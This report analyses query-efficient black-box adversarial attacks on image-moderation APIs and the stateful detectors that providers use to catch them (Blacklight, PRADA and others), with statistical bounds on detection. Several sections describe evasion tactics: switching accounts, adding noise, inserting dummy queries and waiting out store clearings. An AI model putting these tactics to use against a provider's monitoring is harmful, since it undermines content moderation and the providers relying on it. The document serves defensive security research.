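# Adversarial attacks that need few API calls: how detectable and how practical they are

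## Attacks through an API and the traces they leave

Many companies run machine-learning models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends an input to the API and gets back an answer, and each such exchange is called a query. The customer never receives the model itself, and the provider can log every input together with the account that sent it and the time. Those logs are the provider's main evidence for telling attackers from customers.

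A photo-sharing site that wants to keep violent pictures off its pages can pass each upload through a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. OpenAI offers one that accepts text and images and is free up to a rate limit, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The worked example in OpenAI's documentation is a frame from a war film, which gets a violence score above 0.8. An attacker might want to post that frame so that people still recognise it but the classifier doesn't flag it.

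The attacker's tool is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" has a precise meaning here. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, y for the correct label and f for the classifier. Then x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The double bars measure the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. Researchers mostly use two measures:

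- The ℓ∞ norm counts only the colour value that changed most. Values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255, a common choice, no value may move by more than eight steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each image treated as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 10 comes to six or seven of those steps per value if the change is even across the picture.

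An attacker who has the model's files can use them to calculate how the output responds to each pixel, and therefore which change to make. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these the most practical attacks because they go through interfaces built for normal use.

The difficulty of a black-box attack depends a good deal on what the API returns. A hard label gives only the top class. A soft label gives a score for every class, so an attacker who sees a violence score fall from 0.82 to 0.79 knows that the last change helped. OpenAI's endpoint returns both a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Other services return something in between. The sample answer in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* grades violence as "LIKELY" and racy content as "POSSIBLE", and large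 recognition services often return scores for only the few most likely classes. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found only one designed for this last case, though it is common in practice. The attacker may also see less than the API returns. A photo site, for example, could receive full scores while the person uploading learns only whether the picture was posted.

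An attacker can also work out an adversarial example on a substitute model, whose internals are open, and then send the finished image to the real target. This is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two models draw the boundaries between classes in similar places. The attacker can train the substitute or obtain an existing one. One source of substitutes is model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. When the target is a language model, this is usually called distillation. Some people extract a model because they want the copy, others to prepare a transfer attack. Sending the finished image may take a single query, while building the substitute may take none or a great many, depending on where its training labels come from.

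### From a million queries to a few hundred

In 2017 researchers regarded transfer attacks as cumbersome, because a good substitute model seemed to require something close to the target's own training data. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only hard labels and no substitute. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, which can be plain noise, and moves toward the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Progress is slow because each answer is only a yes or no. The attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, when run until it could improve no further. Brendel and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who only wants a change too small to see needs far fewer.

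They also tried the attack on two commercial image recognition models that Clarifai sells through an API, one for brand names and one for celebrities. The attack worked on the samples they showed, but these models were harder to fool than the research classifiers, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

Later papers usually quote a figure lower than 1.2 million queries for the Boundary Attack. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write that the attack needs over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later methods cut this number by a factor of ten to a thousand.

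Much of the early reduction in queries came from using more of the model's answers. The Boundary Attack discards every step that lands on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) used the answers from both sides to estimate which way the boundary runs, and then moved accordingly. They wanted to use fewer queries because providers charge for them and limit their rate. Google's vision API allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 1.2 million queries would take about eleven hours.

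In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) used their queries to try out many directions instead of estimating the boundary. They aimed for results with fewer than 1,000 queries. By their account, no earlier hard-label paper had reported results in that range on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for such tests. Soft-label attacks had already gone from hundreds of thousands of queries per image to under a thousand. Maho and colleagues traced the basic ingredients of their approach back to 1997 and to work on removing hidden watermarks from images, where the attacker also queries a sealed detector repeatedly.

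By 2025, NIST described recent techniques as typically needing fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a fair summary, but a query count is hard to interpret without ε, the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. Maho and colleagues reported attack success rates, the share of attempted adversarial examples that fool the target within ε and the query budget. With 500 queries, SurFree succeeded on 90% of images when ε was an ℓ2 distance of 30, on 44% when it was 10, and on 23% when it was 5. With 2,000 queries, the success rate at a distance of 5 rose only to 50%.

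Debenedetti and colleagues ran several attacks against one ResNet-50 classifier and recorded how many queries each took to bring the median change to the images down to a fixed size. They also counted how many of those queries still got the label the attacker was trying to escape. In a moderation system, those queries would be flagged.

| Attack | Median change reached | Median queries | Share flagged |
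|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 distance 10 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 distance 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 distance 10 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 distance 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | 328 | 74% |

The Boundary Attack needs 4,555, over 100,000 or 1.2 million queries, depending on how small the change to each image must be and how many images the attack must work on. OPT, a later attack, took more queries than the Boundary Attack on this measure.

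Researchers are still working on the hard-label problem. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) and *GuidedRay* (2026) address the same problem.

### The query footprint

Attack papers usually report the number of queries, but a provider can learn much more from its logs. In this report, an attack's query footprint is everything the attack leaves in those logs. The footprint has at least six dimensions, and it can be large on one and small on another.

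- *Number of queries.* This is the plain total, for one adversarial example or for the whole campaign.
- *Likeness to one another.* An attack that refines the war-film frame step by step sends hundreds of near-copies of one picture. Stateful detectors, which store past queries and judge each new one against them, can look for exactly this.
- *Likeness to ordinary traffic.* A moderation API for a photo site mostly receives holiday snaps, pets and food. Pictures overlaid with noise stand out from these, even one at a time.
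- *Share flagged as bad content.* Whenever the attacker's altered frame still looks violent to the classifier, the attempt itself produces a flag. OpenAI's documentation suggests "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content" as one use of the results, so these queries can cost an attacker more than the others.
- *Spread over accounts.* A thousand queries from one account look different from ten queries from each of a hundred, at least to a provider that counts by account.
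- *Spread over time.* The same thousand queries can arrive within a minute or over several months.

Two hypothetical attackers each use a single account on the moderation API. One sends 400 versions of the war-film frame in ten minutes, and most of them are flagged. The other sends 5,000 different, harmless-looking photographs over a month to train a substitute model. The second attacker sends more than twelve times as many images but, apart from using the same number of accounts, is less conspicuous on every other dimension.

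An attack that sends fewer flagged queries may well send more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to reduce flagged queries. Their version of HopSkipJump for the ℓ2 norm cut them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that attacks designed this way can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged. The reduction in flagged queries may also be too small to help the attacker, since *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred are plenty to make defenders suspicious.

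The literature uses "stealthy" to describe both inputs and sequences of queries. A stealthy input has a change that people cannot see, for which ε is the usual proxy. A stealthy query sequence does not stand out in the provider's logs. The Boundary Attack at full length produces a very stealthy input, but it needs about a million near-identical queries. Against a commercial detector of explicit images, one of the redesigned attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median change of 32/255 with 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original attack. Its queries were less conspicuous, but the changes to the pictures were noticeable. A human moderator looking at the posted image might catch the redesigned attack and miss the Boundary Attack, while a program checking the logs might do the opposite.

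### The claim in five premises

Interest in attacks that need few queries has grown as good image generators have become available. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a generator to make training images for a substitute model, and queried the target only to label a selection of them. They reported better results than earlier methods with a hundredth of the query budget, and described such attacks as "straightforward to deploy yet difficult to defend against".

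The argument from few queries to a practical threat is rarely written out in full. It seems to need five premises.

1. Detectors act on accumulated queries. An alarm goes off once the evidence from many queries passes a detection threshold, the score above which the detector reports an attack. Chen and colleagues had something like this in mind in 2019, when they wrote that a system could treat a large number of similar queries within a short time as fraud, and so filter out attacks that use queries wastefully.

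2. A short run of queries leaves little evidence. Suya and colleagues mention the wish to avoid suspicion as one reason for attackers to limit their queries, alongside rate limits and cost.

3. Attacks can succeed with a short run. The query counts since 2017 are the main support for this, and Shi and colleagues add that generated images can take over work that queries used to do.

4. Such attacks therefore go undetected. If an attack succeeds before the evidence reaches the threshold, the provider never gets an alarm.

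5. Undetected attacks are practical. For Chen and colleagues the number of queries "directly determines the level of the threat" from a hard-label attack, and Shi and colleagues conclude that attacks like theirs are a significant threat to deployed systems.

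## What query detectors measure and how their thresholds are set

Whether detectors act on accumulated queries, as stated in the first premise, depends on what they measure. Some count queries. Others measure how similar an account's queries are to each other, how much they differ as a group from ordinary traffic, or how many fall close to a decision boundary.

Security guidance most clearly recommends a simple count of queries. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, recommends that providers limit both the total number and the rate of a user's queries. A newer wording, which Prompt Risk DB reproduces, explains that limits slow down black-box optimisation and make it harder for an attacker to refine adversarial inputs. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has a nearly identical requirement. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, guidance from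 a nonprofit that works on software security, goes a little further and lists rate limits, the handling of anomalous inputs and the handling of unwanted series of inputs as separate controls.

A volume limit high enough for ordinary customers does little to stop an attack that needs few queries. At 1,800 requests per minute, Google's limit in 2019, an attack of 1,000 queries takes about 33 seconds. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop a customer sorting photographs from one holiday. The detectors in the rest of this section are research designs that examine what the queries contain.

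### Likeness within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first detector to use past queries to catch someone in the act of making an adversarial example. The provider keeps each account's queries for a limited time, or keeps a fixed number of the latest ones. When a new picture x arrives, a small neural network E, the similarity encoder, turns it into a list of 256 numbers. The detector then finds the 50 stored queries from the same account whose lists lie closest, and averages the distances:

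s(x) = (1/50) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖, summed over the 50 nearest neighbours xᵢ

If s(x) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query.

The detector uses an encoder because raw pixels are a poor measure of how alike two pictures look. Shifting a photograph slightly sideways leaves it looking the same but changes most of its pixel values. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to place a picture close to its rotated, shifted or brightened copy and at least a set margin away from a different picture. The encoder's lists of numbers also take up less space than the pictures, and the provider doesn't have to keep customers' photographs.

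Chen, Carlini and Wagner chose 50 neighbours as a compromise. A harmless picture may have one or two close neighbours by chance, but rarely 50, so averaging over more neighbours lets the provider set a threshold that catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate. This gain levels off at around 50. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the detector can't flag anything until it has enough neighbours to average over. An account's first 50 queries therefore cannot trigger it, even if they are all copies of the same picture, but the 51st can.

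Their results suggest that the detector fires at almost exactly that point. After each detection, the provider can clear the account's stored queries, which restarts the count. In their tests on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections. NES, which tries many nearby points to estimate which way to move, needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one detection per 51 queries.

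Chen, Carlini and Wagner count detections because the provider in their scheme cancels an account each time it detects an attack, so the count equals the number of accounts the attacker uses up. The most effective disguised attack they tried still used up 97 accounts to produce one adversarial example. They assume that the attacker needs something like a valid credit card or phone number to open each account. They point out that their detector cannot catch a transfer attack prepared entirely offline, because there is no sequence of queries to examine.

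### Likeness across all accounts

The 50 queries that each account can make without being flagged matter more when accounts are cheap to open. An attacker with a hundred accounts can make 5,000 queries that the detector cannot flag, which is more than most hard-label attacks now need for one image. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that ignores accounts and compares each query with queries from all users.

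A provider could in principle get the same effect by treating all customers as one account under the older scheme, but the comparisons take too long. With a million small pictures in the store, Li and colleagues measured a delay of 240 times what the classifier itself needs to answer. Blacklight avoids this by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint that a computer can look up almost instantly:

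1. It adds a secret random picture, the salt, to the query, wraps values past 255 round to the start, divides by 50 and drops the remainder. Each colour value is now one of six numbers, and most small changes have disappeared.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger pictures). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so 3,053 of these overlapping windows.
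3. It passes each window through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. Identical windows give identical numbers, but nobody can work back from the number to the window.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. An attacker who doesn't know the secret values cannot predict which windows these will come from.
5. It looks for stored fingerprints that share hashes with the new one. If any single earlier picture shares more than 25 of the 50, Blacklight flags the query, and the provider refuses to answer it.

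Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, and none if the rounded value stays the same. The share of the 50 hashes left unchanged is roughly the share of windows left unchanged. With a threshold of 25, Blacklight therefore flags a picture when more than about half of its windows match those of one earlier picture.

Two near-copies are enough to trigger this rule, even if they come from different accounts and arrive hours apart. The rule doesn't depend on queries accumulating, so for Blacklight the premise is false as stated. To evade it, an attack has to avoid sending pictures that resemble each other, but nearly all the query-based attacks of the time sent similar pictures from the start. Li and colleagues found that the average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two harmless pictures.

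Blacklight is usually said to detect attacks after 2 to 6 queries, or after fewer than 40 for the Boundary Attack. These figures come from the first version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) and are slightly rounded, since the same version reports 7 queries for HopSkipJump and 48 for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet. The 2022 version covers eight attacks on four tasks, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It first flagged seven of the attacks after 2 to 8 queries on average, on every task. It flagged the Boundary Attack after 18 queries on digits, 22 on traffic signs, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 42 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues note that this attack starts from an image of another class, so its first queries are less similar to one another.

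Blacklight can stop an attacker who continues after being detected, but only because it keeps flagging the attacker's queries. It flagged at least 96% of queries for seven of the attacks and between 64% and 95% for the Boundary Attack. When those queries were refused, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same kind of test, the account-based detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner flagged less than 2% of queries, as expected, because it starts again after every 51 queries. Against this detector, between 78% and 100% of attackers who kept switching accounts eventually got their adversarial example.

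Li and colleagues also tried to anticipate attacks much shorter than any that existed. They took recorded attacks on CIFAR-10 and thinned them out evenly to a small number of queries. At 50 queries Blacklight still caught between 89% and 100%, depending on the attack. At 10 queries the results spread out:

| Attack, thinned to 10 queries | Share detected |
|---|---|
| ECO (soft labels) | 100% |
| NES (soft labels) | 95% |
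| HopSkipJump (hard labels) | 91% |
| Boundary Attack (hard labels) | 48% |
| NES (hard labels) | 31% |

They also simulated an attacker who learns from each query exactly what the model's own files would reveal. Blacklight caught 81% of these attacks, which finished in about three queries on average. A thinned recording only approximates a real ten-query attack, which would have to take larger steps between queries and might look quite different. Still, very short attacks of this kind were often detectable, and their detectability depended more on how they moved than on how many queries they sent.

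Both designs discard old queries, so the provider also has to choose how long to keep them. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's store about once a day. An attacker could then wait for the next clearing after each refusal, but the fastest attack they tested would have needed 1,092 clearings, or about three years. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated that, with a store that goes back 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise set off 97 detections would take over a year if the attacker waited out each one. They put the cost of storage at no more than 14 cents per customer per month.

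### Judging the account as a whole

A detector can also test whether an account's queries, taken together, are distributed like an ordinary customer's. *PRADA* (2018) describes such a detector for catching model extraction. It measures the distance from each new picture to the nearest earlier picture from the same account that the model put in the same class. An ordinary customer's distances roughly form a bell curve. People who extract models often make synthetic pictures by moving earlier ones a fixed step, so the same distances recur and the curve has spikes.

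PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the distances depart further from a normal distribution. It raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold δ. It runs the test only once it has more than 100 distances, because W means little with fewer, so it is the slowest of the three to start. When Li and colleagues tried it on attacks that build adversarial examples, it needed 111 to 115 queries to detect them, compared with 52 to 54 for the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner.

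In *PRADA*'s tests, the detector caught one well-known extraction attack after 120 queries to a digit classifier and after 430 to a traffic-sign classifier. These counts depend as much on the attack as on the detector, because the attacker began with real pictures, 100 of digits or 430 of signs, and the detector raised the alarm soon after the switch to synthetic ones. By then, the attacker could already train a substitute on the real pictures alone. With the best training method in the paper, this substitute reached an agreement score of 83% with the digit classifier, but only 32% with the traffic-sign classifier. Another attack sent 5,000 random pictures before it changed its pattern, and PRADA needed over 5,000 queries to detect it.

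The right value of δ depended on the customers. For digits, a threshold as high as 0.96 gave no false alarms. For traffic signs, it had to be lowered to 0.87 because one simulated customer was a car, which sends a series of very similar pictures as it drives towards a sign and then jumps to the next sign. This pattern doesn't produce a bell curve either. At 0.87, PRADA missed one of the four attacks. At 0.94, it caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for the car.

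More queries can make an attack harder for PRADA to detect, which would not happen with a detector that simply accumulated evidence. An attacker could add dummy pictures that fill in the bell curve. The PRADA paper estimates that this would take at least three to ten dummies for every useful query.

SEAT also targets model extraction, but it measures similarity with a trained encoder, much as Chen, Carlini and Wagner do. It relies on extraction queries resembling one another in a different way from ordinary ones, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). Its developers trained the encoder on deliberately difficult examples to make it harder to fool. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65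 accounts to copy one model. An attacker who only needs a rough copy may need fewer.

Nearness to the decision boundary is the least developed of these measures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that compares the model's scores for its two most likely classes. When the two are almost equal, the picture is close to a boundary, and the detector flags accounts that send many such pictures. Hard-label attacks send many of their queries near the boundary. Lee and colleagues object that the alarm may come too late, since an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to succeeding and can finish from another account or on a substitute model. The detector would presumably also flag a customer whose photographs are hard to classify.

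### Where the thresholds come from

Developers set these detectors' thresholds using harmless traffic. They choose an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary queries, accounts or time windows that the detector wrongly flags, and make the detector as sensitive as that rate allows. They then measure how many attacks it catches at that setting. Chen, Carlini and Wagner imagined a customer who sends the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order, and chose the threshold that would flag 0.1% of those images. *FDINet* (2023), which compares several extraction detectors, tuned both PRADA and SEAT to a low false-positive rate on a separate set of harmless images.

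False-positive rates are hard to compare because Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure them per query, while PRADA's tests measure them per block of 50 queries. Even a low per-query rate can lead to false alarms for many customers. If each image had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of at least one. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's scheme, one alarm can be enough for the customer to lose the account, and they concede that a provider may need a lower rate in practice.

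Blacklight's false alarms do less harm, because the customer loses one answer rather than the account. At its default threshold, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless test pictures on each of the four tasks. Li and colleagues then collected 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words. With exact duplicates removed, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. They also mention that Facebook's moderation systems handled about 300 million images a day. At that volume, a system with a 0.1% false alarm rate would refuse 300,000 harmless images a day, and one with the rate for snails would refuse about three million.

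A shared store also makes false matches more likely as it fills up. If two harmless pictures match with a small probability p, independently of all the others, a new picture matches at least one of n stored pictures with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about np when np is small. To keep this rate at 0.1% with one day of Facebook's images in the store, p would have to be around three in a trillion. An account-based detector compares far fewer pictures, so it can use a much looser threshold for a match.

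### A rounding model of the trade-off

A more sensitive detector catches more attack queries but also flags more harmless ones. Hooda and colleagues tried to work out how much detection is possible at a given false-positive rate, starting with a toy model that keeps only the rounding step from detectors like Blacklight.

In the model, a picture is a list of d numbers. The detector rounds each number to the nearest whole number and flags a query if its rounded list matches that of an earlier query. Each harmless picture scatters around its own grid point and counts as a false positive if it rounds to any other point. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each number in a picture. Rounding bins are one unit wide, so β is the size of the noise in bin widths.

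Their Theorem 3.1 relates the detection rate α_det to the false-positive rate α_fp. As printed, it reads

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d · (1 − α_fp)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last step of the proof contains a slip. For a number in the middle of its bin, 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the probability that the noise pushes it out, and raising this to the power d gives the probability that *all* d numbers leave their bins. But the query escapes detection as soon as any one of them does, as the preceding line of the proof correctly has it. The probability of escape is

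P = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

and the bound should be α_det ≤ 1 − P · (1 − α_fp).

The printed theorem is still true. All the numbers leaving their bins is a rarer event than at least one leaving, so the printed bound only allows the detector more success than it can really have. It is far too loose to be of use, though. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with d = 3,072, and noise of β = 0.2, it permits a detector that misses one query in 10^5855. The corrected formula gives a very different picture:

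| Noise β, in bin widths | Chance that one given number leaves its bin | Chance that the query escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.006% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 0.09% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | practically 100% |

The detector catches nearly everything when the noise is a tenth of a bin, but nearly nothing when it is a fifth. When P is close to 1, the corrected bound shrinks to α_det ≤ α_fp, so the detector flags attack queries no more often than harmless ones. Larger pictures escape more often because they contain more numbers that can leave their bins. At β = 0.1, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels escapes about 8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the small one. These percentages are lower bounds because they assume that every number starts in the middle of its bin.

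A defender can widen the bins so that the same noise covers a smaller fraction of each, but then more unrelated photographs round to the same list. Blacklight's bins are 50 colour steps wide, so β = 0.1 corresponds to noise of 5 steps and β = 0.2 to noise of 10. Blacklight is less brittle than the toy model because it needs only 26 of 50 hashes to match, rather than the whole picture. Each hash is still brittle on a smaller scale, because it changes if a single value in its window crosses the edge of a bin.

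Hooda and colleagues also prove a bound for detectors that compare distances between features, with no rounding. Here the detection rate can be at most the probability that the noise, taken as one straight-line distance, is shorter than

(K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp)

M is the average distance between two harmless pictures. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the detector's features scale any distance, so K_U/K_L is at least 1. The bound therefore limits detection only once the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs, which would make the attacker's picture unrecognisable. The bound confirms the direction of the trade-off but doesn't help a provider choose a threshold.

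### Measured trade-offs and harmless look-alikes

The measurements are more informative than the theorems here. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight alongside PIHA, a detector that Choi, Shin and Choi introduced in *PIHA* (2023). PIHA blurs the picture slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. It then compares these patterns between queries. Because the blocks are coarse, small changes to individual pixels should affect PIHA less than Blacklight.

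Varying each detector's threshold showed that, in every setting, a higher detection rate came with a higher false-positive rate, and that more noise worsened this trade-off. False positives were estimated from up to a million images, and detection from 100 images with added noise. PIHA did better than Blacklight on small images. On ImageNet, both did badly once the noise level β passed 0.01. Pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1, so this would be noise of only two or three colour steps.

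Most of these attacks send noisy copies of the picture to estimate which way to change it. Hooda and colleagues found that estimates from noisier copies were less useful for fooling the classifier. An attacker who adds more noise to spread the queries out and escape the detector therefore learns less from each answer and will probably need more queries. Later attacks on these detectors try to find the smallest amount of noise that still avoids detection.

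Query detection relies on harmless pictures differing a good deal from one another, but in plenty of real traffic they don't. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on stills from camera footage, in which the background hardly changes. With its default settings, it flagged all 100 harmless sequences of 50 stills at the small picture size and 96 of 100 at the large one. They then tuned it for the best overall accuracy on their data, which eliminated the false alarms but reduced the share of attack sequences it caught from 100% to 53% for small pictures and 41% for large ones. This is much worse than the result of Blacklight's original tests, which used different settings and traffic.

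Lee and colleagues' detector uses similarity only as a first filter. When it finds a run of similar pictures, it takes the scores the model gave them, in order, and applies a standard statistical test for whether each score depends on the earlier ones. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the scores drift. Stills from a car-park camera don't depend on the model's answers. In the test with the stills, the detector caught every attack sequence and raised no false alarms. When the attacks were mixed into a longer stream of ImageNet pictures, the false-positive rate was between 3% and 9%. Camera stills were also used to set the detector's thresholds, so it might perform worse on other kinds of repetitive traffic.

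The extra test needs more data than a comparison of two fingerprints, so Lee and colleagues run it only after finding at least 15 similar pictures. Waiting for these pictures restores some of the delay that Blacklight had removed. On average, their detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

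## How much evidence a short run of queries gives a detector

The second premise, that a short run of queries gives any detector little evidence, is true only if each query reveals little.

The simplest case is a detector that judges every query by itself. If it flags each attack query with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all n queries pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector flags each attack query independently with probability p = 1%, the chance that it flags none is 97% for three queries, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. For any small p, this chance is about 37% at 1/p queries and falls quickly after that, so whether a run counts as short depends on p. A run of 100 queries has a 90% chance of getting past a detector that flags one attack query in 1,000, but only a 0.003% chance if the detector flags one in ten.

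The formula assumes that flags are independent, but a stateful detector's flags depend on earlier queries. Against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, for example, an attacker's chance of going undetected stays at 100% for the first 50 near-copies and then drops to nearly zero.

Independence can also fail in a way that helps attackers. Suppose that half of all attacks never trigger the detector, while the other half trigger it with 2% of their queries. The average is still 1%, but half of the attacks now go undetected for 1,000 queries, compared with 0.004% under the formula. Any such variation between attacks raises the share that goes undetected, so a provider that puts an average flag rate over many kinds of attack into the formula will overestimate its protection.

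Treating related samples of harmless traffic as independent also makes a detector look more reliable than it is. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested a detector on 960 samples of harmless traffic and got no false alarms. If the samples were independent, this would put the false-positive rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from one week share the same news, homework deadlines and heavy users. If each week counts as one sample, the result only shows that the rate is below about 12%.

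### What one query is worth

A flag also means little unless the provider knows how often the detector flags harmless queries. If it flags 1% of attack queries and 1% of harmless ones, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries will almost certainly be flagged at least once, but so will a customer who sends 1,000. The provider needs to know how much more likely an attacker is than a customer to send a given query.

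The likelihood ratio measures this. If a certain kind of picture makes up 2% of an attacker's queries and 1% of a customer's, then seeing one doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker. For independent queries the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up. The average logarithm per attack query is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average of ln( q(X) / h(X) ) over attack queries X

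Here q(X) is how often the query X occurs in attack traffic, and h(X) is how often it occurs in harmless traffic. D is zero if the two kinds of traffic are identical and positive otherwise. If a detector flags 1% of attack queries and 0.1% of harmless ones, its flags give D = 0.014. If it flags 1% of both, its flags give D = 0 and can't distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, however many there are.

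In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that uses these ratios one at a time. Applied to an API, it keeps a running product for each account and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. The chance that a harmless account will ever set off the alarm, however long it stays, is then at most α. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a very general limit on how fast such tests can be. Any test that keeps false alarms to α and is certain to catch the attack eventually needs, on average, at least

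ln(1/α) / D

attack queries. Wald's test approaches this limit as α gets smaller.

With D = 0.01, each attack query raises the odds of an attack by about 1% on average. Setting α = 1% requires the odds to rise a hundredfold, which takes about 460 queries. A millionfold rise takes about 1,380, so cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 10,000 only triples the number of queries. A provider with a million customers would probably want the stricter setting, since at α = 1% up to 10,000 of them could eventually face a false alarm.

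If a detector gives each query a score, and the scores of attack and harmless queries follow bell curves of the same width, then D is half the squared distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations. A D of 0.01 puts the centres only 0.14 standard deviations apart, so the curves almost coincide.

The limit applies to a detector that can wait as long as it likes, but an attacker may stop after n queries. For the bell curves, the catch rate of the best possible detector that judges the account once, at the end, is easy to calculate:

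| Attack queries, D = 0.01 | Caught, if 1% of harmless accounts are flagged | Caught, if one in a million is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 55% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 39% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 99.9% |

A standard inequality also limits detection without assuming bell curves. After n queries, any detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(nD/2). *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses this inequality to study hidden radio transmissions. With D = 0.01, the limit is 12 percentage points after three queries and 22 after ten. From 200 queries onwards, the inequality no longer rules anything out.

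So the premise is right for D = 0.01. A detector that raises alarms fairly readily has about an even chance of catching a 300-query attack, and one that requires strong evidence is very unlikely to catch it.

### When one or two queries are enough

The D of 0.01 is only an illustration, and some detectors get far more evidence from each query. Blacklight flags about 96% of attack queries and 0.1% of harmless ones. If those flags were independent, D would be about 6.5, which is 650 times as much evidence per query as in the illustration. The limit would then be less than one query at α = 1% and about two at α = one in a million, which fits with Blacklight's early detections.

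More generally, suppose an attacker keeps sending a kind of query that makes up only a share s of harmless traffic. Each query adds ln(1/s) to the total. If s is one in a million, each adds 13.8, so a single query meets even the stricter threshold. A second copy of the war-film frame, identical except for faint noise, could be such a query. If harmless customers never send this kind of query, D is infinite and the lower limit on the number of queries disappears.

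In practice the provider has to learn what is rare from past traffic, which limits how much it can conclude from one observation. With 320 harmless examples, it can say at most that a new one looks more extreme than all of them, which would happen by chance about once in 321 times. Khilar's detector turns such rankings into evidence week by week, and with 320 examples a single week can add at most 2.24 to the total. Reaching ln(100) = 4.6 therefore takes at least three weeks, even if the attack is obvious.

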